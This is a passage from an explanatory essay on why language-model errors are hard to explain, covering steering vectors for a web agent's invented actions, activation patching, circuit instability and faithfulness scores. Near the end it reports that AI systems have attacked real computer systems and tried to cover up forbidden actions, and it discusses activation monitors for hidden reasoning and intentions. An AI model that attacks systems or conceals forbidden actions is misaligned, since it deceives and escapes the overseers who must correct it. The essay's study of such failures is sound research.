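The researchers then turned the probe from layer 17 into a steering vector and added it at the point where the model starts to specify the element. In the table, a "fix" is a change from a hallucination to a valid action, and a "break" is the reverse. The original prompts gave the actions in JSON, a data format with brackets and quotation marks, and the new ones used a numbered list.

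| Steering strength | Fix rate, JSON | Break rate, JSON | Fix rate, numbered list | Break rate, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

Without steering, 326 of every 1,000 actions are hallucinations. Steering at strength 40 would leave about 48 of these and add about 47 new ones, lowering the rate from 32.6% to about 9.5%. At strength 80, steering corrected no hallucinations and spoiled 96.9% of the valid actions.

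This is a large improvement, but the sample was small. The percentages are consistent with steering correcting 35 of about 41 hallucinations. An action also counts as corrected if it is on the list, even if it does nothing to help the agent find a Tesla.

Changing the format cut the highest fix rate from 85.4% to 58.1% on the same tasks. A direction that represented only the tendency to invent elements should work about equally well in both formats, so this one evidently also depends on how the prompt presents the actions.

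Interventions on particular components were much less effective. The researchers tried more than 40 combinations of attention heads and MLPs, mostly amplifying heads and weakening MLPs. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations and broke 2.4% of the valid actions. A combination that also included the heads in layer 27 fixed 5.9% and broke 27.6%. Applying the steering vector at one point in the network can change the outcome, but nobody has found the components that normally determine it.

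Looking at the model's features did not explain the errors either. Aghzal and colleagues applied a published set of 131,072 features to layer 27 and picked the ten whose activity differed most between hallucinated and valid actions. Most of these promoted words unrelated to the errors. The researchers suggest that features learned from ordinary text miss concepts that matter only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal, and they recommend training new features on records of agents at work. Their explanation is plausible, but a failure with one set of features at one layer is weak evidence that the model has no interpretable features for this behaviour.

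### No matching correct run

Activation patching works best on two prompts that differ in one controlled way. A hallucinated action and a valid one usually come from different websites, tasks and histories, so patching between them would change all of these at once.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs from successes. They took steps where the model had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list, and ran the model again. The model hallucinated in only 38% of cases. In the others, it chose another action from the list, so a missing option is not enough to cause the error.

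Once the two runs in a pair take different actions, they also reach different pages. At the next step, they chose the same action only 28.1% of the time, and only about half of the words found on either page appeared on both. Swapping activations between the runs at that point would no longer test a single difference. This makes an error especially hard to trace when it starts with a bad decision several steps earlier.

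The 38% still have some use, because each one gives two prompts that differ by a single list entry and lead to different kinds of action. Researchers could patch between them within that one step. They would have to check that the model invented a name, because it could have copied the removed element's name from the page description if the description still mentions it.

An error can be much easier to explain when matched prompts exist. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The two versions of each question differ only in that sentence, so the researchers could trace its effect through the model. Features that detect harm interact with a refusal feature and reduce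 attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

That error is unusually easy to study because the researchers can trigger it at will by adding a sentence. Nobody has a comparable sentence that makes Qwen invent a search box.

### Similar errors, different sources

To find out which part of the prompt leads the model to write "Search", Aghzal and colleagues added noise to one part at a time. Noise in the action list cut the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, while noise in the task description left it at 0.67. The action list clearly matters, but it has many entries, and this experiment does not show which of them lead to the error or why.

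The researchers also restored the original activations one at a time while leaving the noise in the list. The largest recovery, 0.36, came from layer 27. This is the model's last layer, so the restored activation may already contain the finished prediction. If so, the recovery does not show where the model computed that prediction. Restoring only an attention or MLP output recovered at most 0.075.

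Even the list does not matter on every step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element, so the model could copy its name from the record of previous actions, and noise in the list did not change its choice. An average over all steps would mix the effects of the list and the record and describe neither well.

The same problem affects simple tasks. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately combined addition and entity binding, two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handles differently. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and has to recall what one box contains. The researchers extracted a single circuit, containing 5% of the model's connections, from a dataset with equal numbers of examples of each task.

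| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is at least as faithful to each task as the circuit made for that task alone. Almost all of its connections appear in at least one of the separate circuits. Someone who did not know that the dataset contained two tasks would see a high faithfulness score and could easily mistake the circuit for a single mechanism.

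Rai and colleagues then looked for such mixtures within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as word order or the number of people in an IOI sentence, and tested whether a circuit extracted from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction, and seven in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about the first object but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

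Their remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for a circuit:

1. For every prompt, estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer.
2. Group the prompts with similar patterns of contributions.
3. Extract a separate circuit from each group.

They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the model uses different mechanisms, and test them by checking how well each circuit works on the other groups.

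These experiments used tasks the models do reasonably well, and they did not examine errors separately. But if right answers to one kind of question can come from several mechanisms, wrong answers probably can too. The CarMax error might come from a habit of searching first, while another hallucination might come from copying a name incorrectly. Researchers could sort errors in the same way if they measured contributions to the answer the model actually gave. They would also need enough errors to fill every group.

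### Errors caused by damage

Researchers who lack matched pairs can instead damage a component and see whether the model makes an error. Aghzal and colleagues did this on steps where the model had chosen a valid action. They multiplied the output of one MLP at a time by ten, and in a separate experiment they added noise to one attention head at a time.

Some of this damage did cause hallucinations, but they differed from those the model produces when undamaged. A natural hallucination such as "Search make, model, or keyword" is well formed and suits the task. Amplifying the MLP in layer 15 changed one valid element name into "VA R-1000000000", followed by more zeros. When the researchers amplified a head and an MLP together, "job-seekers" became "for-job-seekers", which looks like a copying error. Other induced names, such as "discussion", are ordinary words but not clear attempts at the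 task.

A component can therefore be necessary for a valid action without causing the model's natural errors. To name an element correctly, the model has to copy a long string of characters exactly, and damage to any part of that process will produce a string that is not on the list. If the researchers had counted only how often the damage caused hallucinations, they might have concluded that they had found the cause of the natural errors.

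The difference in kind is easy to see here because anyone can read the invented names. It would be invisible in IOI, which has only two candidate names, because damage unrelated to the natural cause would still produce the same wrong answer. Experiments on such tasks need a further check, such as whether the damage causes errors on the same prompts that the undamaged model gets wrong.

### Unstable circuits and unreliable scores

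Another approach is to extract one circuit from right answers and another from wrong ones, then compare them. A difference in their connections does not prove that the model uses a different mechanism when it fails, because circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a model repeats a sequence of tokens. Running the circuit-finding method ACDC on five small Pythia models, with rare tokens in some runs and common ones in others, produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped the models repeat common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.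 Circuits also differed between repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. On those models, the same tests showed that the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their connections. The researchers therefore recommend testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding there are two mechanisms, and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

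By this standard, Rai and colleagues found good evidence of different mechanisms in seven pairs of variants, because neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. Different connections in a circuit for right answers and a circuit for errors would not be good evidence on their own.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that many studies test more than the circuit they report. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, researchers often leave all of that head's outgoing connections intact when they test the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

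Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address instability directly. They delete random examples from the dataset, run a circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component enters the final circuit only if the method selects it in more than a set share of the runs, τ. If p is the probability of deleting each example, then with high confidence the selection stays the same for any dataset that differs by at most r additions, removals or replacements:

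r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For example, if τ is 0.95 and the researchers delete each example with 90% probability, r is 5. In tests on image-recognition networks and GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer components, though the two maximums came from different tests.

This is a good remedy for circuits that depend on an accidental choice of examples, but it could make rare errors harder to explain. Suppose a component matters on only one prompt in the dataset, where it causes a mistake. With a deletion probability of 90%, that prompt remains in only a tenth of the runs. If the method selects the component only when the prompt is present, the component appears in at most 10% of the runs, far below the required 95%. In one of Anani and colleagues' examples, the procedure removes neurons that respond to birds from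 a circuit for recognising crocodiles. This gives a cleaner account of how the network recognises crocodiles, but if the network sometimes mistakes a bird for one, the removed neurons might help explain the error.

Even if a search finds a better circuit, the usual faithfulness score may rank it below a worse one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automated methods had found for IOI and three other tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with higher faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, matched the model's answers less often on new prompts.

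Geng and colleagues blame *context distortion*. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works well on these unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness scores had ranked wrongly and searched for a few of the model's original signals to restore. Restoring them reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They propose that circuit studies should also identify the outside signals a circuit depends on.

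The explanation is convincing for many of these pairs, but the test included only wrongly ranked pairs, so it does not show how often the same restorations would make a correct ranking wrong. The practical loss was also small with resample ablation, averaging between 0.9 and 2 percentage points for circuits from the four methods. With only 100 test prompts per task, some of those differences may be due to chance. Replacing signals with zero did far more harm. Among altered versions of the published greater-than circuit, it led to a wrong choice in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 percentage points.

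For most tasks, Geng and colleagues count a circuit as correct when its output matches the model's, even if the model is wrong. This accounts for the model's errors better than rewarding only correct answers. But a test with 100 IOI prompts will contain only about one model error, so the result depends almost entirely on prompts the model answers correctly.

### Errors that come and go

In the strongest models, errors on simple questions are rare and inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong in an earlier trial, and arranged them in groups of four close variants.

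The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, their average score fell to 85.8%. All five could solve every group when one success in several tries was enough, so they do not simply lack the ability. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks miss this problem because they measure the best a model can do, and propose also measuring how reliably it does easy things.

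At these rates, each of the best models makes only about 11 to 22 errors in one pass through the test, spread over 20 kinds of question. Even with 500 errors on one narrow task, Zhang and colleagues could not get an IOI circuit to reproduce even half of the model's mistakes. A model that errs 3% of the time would have to answer almost 17,000 similar questions to make 500 errors.

Inconsistent errors also make it hard to label a prompt as one the model gets wrong. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so two tries at the same question have the same activations until the model picks different tokens. A probe at the end of the prompt could detect that a question is risky, but not which try will fail.

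If a model sometimes answers a question correctly and sometimes incorrectly, researchers can compare a correct and a failed run on the same prompt. Aghzal and colleagues had no such matching run. Researchers can find the first token where the two answers differ. They could then test whether replacing that token in the failed answer repairs it, and study what made the original token likely. This would work best for errors in written reasoning. If a model misreads a picture before it writes anything, the cause may be present in both runs, and the correct answer may be partly luck.

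Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Most of the circuits that researchers have described, however, process only text. The companies that own the leading models also do not publish the weights, so outsiders can collect these errors but cannot trace them to the computations that produced them.

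### Is it enough to detect a failure?

These difficulties have made complete explanations look less attainable, and some researchers now favour more modest aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and that it now measures its progress by experiment.

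Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on fully understanding how models work by breaking them down into interpretable parts, and now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors may have to examine its activations instead. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know why.

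When the team investigates why a model did something harmful, it is trying to explain a failure. It still looks for explanations, but of particular incidents, and it doesn't wait for a full account of the model. This makes its work closer to the study of model errors than the old programme was.

A monitor only has to detect a failure, not explain it, and sometimes detection is enough. A few lines of code could catch every one of the web agent's hallucinations by comparing the action with the list, then prompt the model to try again. This check needs no access to the model's activations and would leave valid actions unchanged. The probe is less accurate, but it gives a warning before the model has written anything.

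No such list exists for most false facts or for hidden intentions. Detectors that read activations could be most useful in these cases, but they are also hardest to test there. To train a probe, researchers need examples they have already labelled as failures. The probe may miss kinds of failure that nobody has recognised, and it can perform poorly even on familiar ones, as Cheang and colleagues found with false facts that a model associates strongly with a person.

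A detector can also stop working without warning. Aghzal and colleagues' probes became much less accurate when the list of actions changed from JSON to numbered lines. Developers who knew what the probes responded to might have foreseen this. Developers who didn't know would have to retest a detector whenever they changed the prompt or the model.

Detecting a failure also doesn't show how to prevent it. If web agents invent search boxes because their training data contains so many of them, developers could add examples of websites without one. If the cause is instead trouble copying long names, developers could shorten the names. A probe that only flags the next action as suspicious doesn't help them choose between these remedies.

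But an incomplete explanation can mislead people too. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Anyone can measure a detector's error rate on new examples, but a persuasive explanation of a few cases may not have an error rate to measure. People could have mistaken the web agent's steering vector for a general hallucination direction if Aghzal and colleagues had not tried it on a second format.
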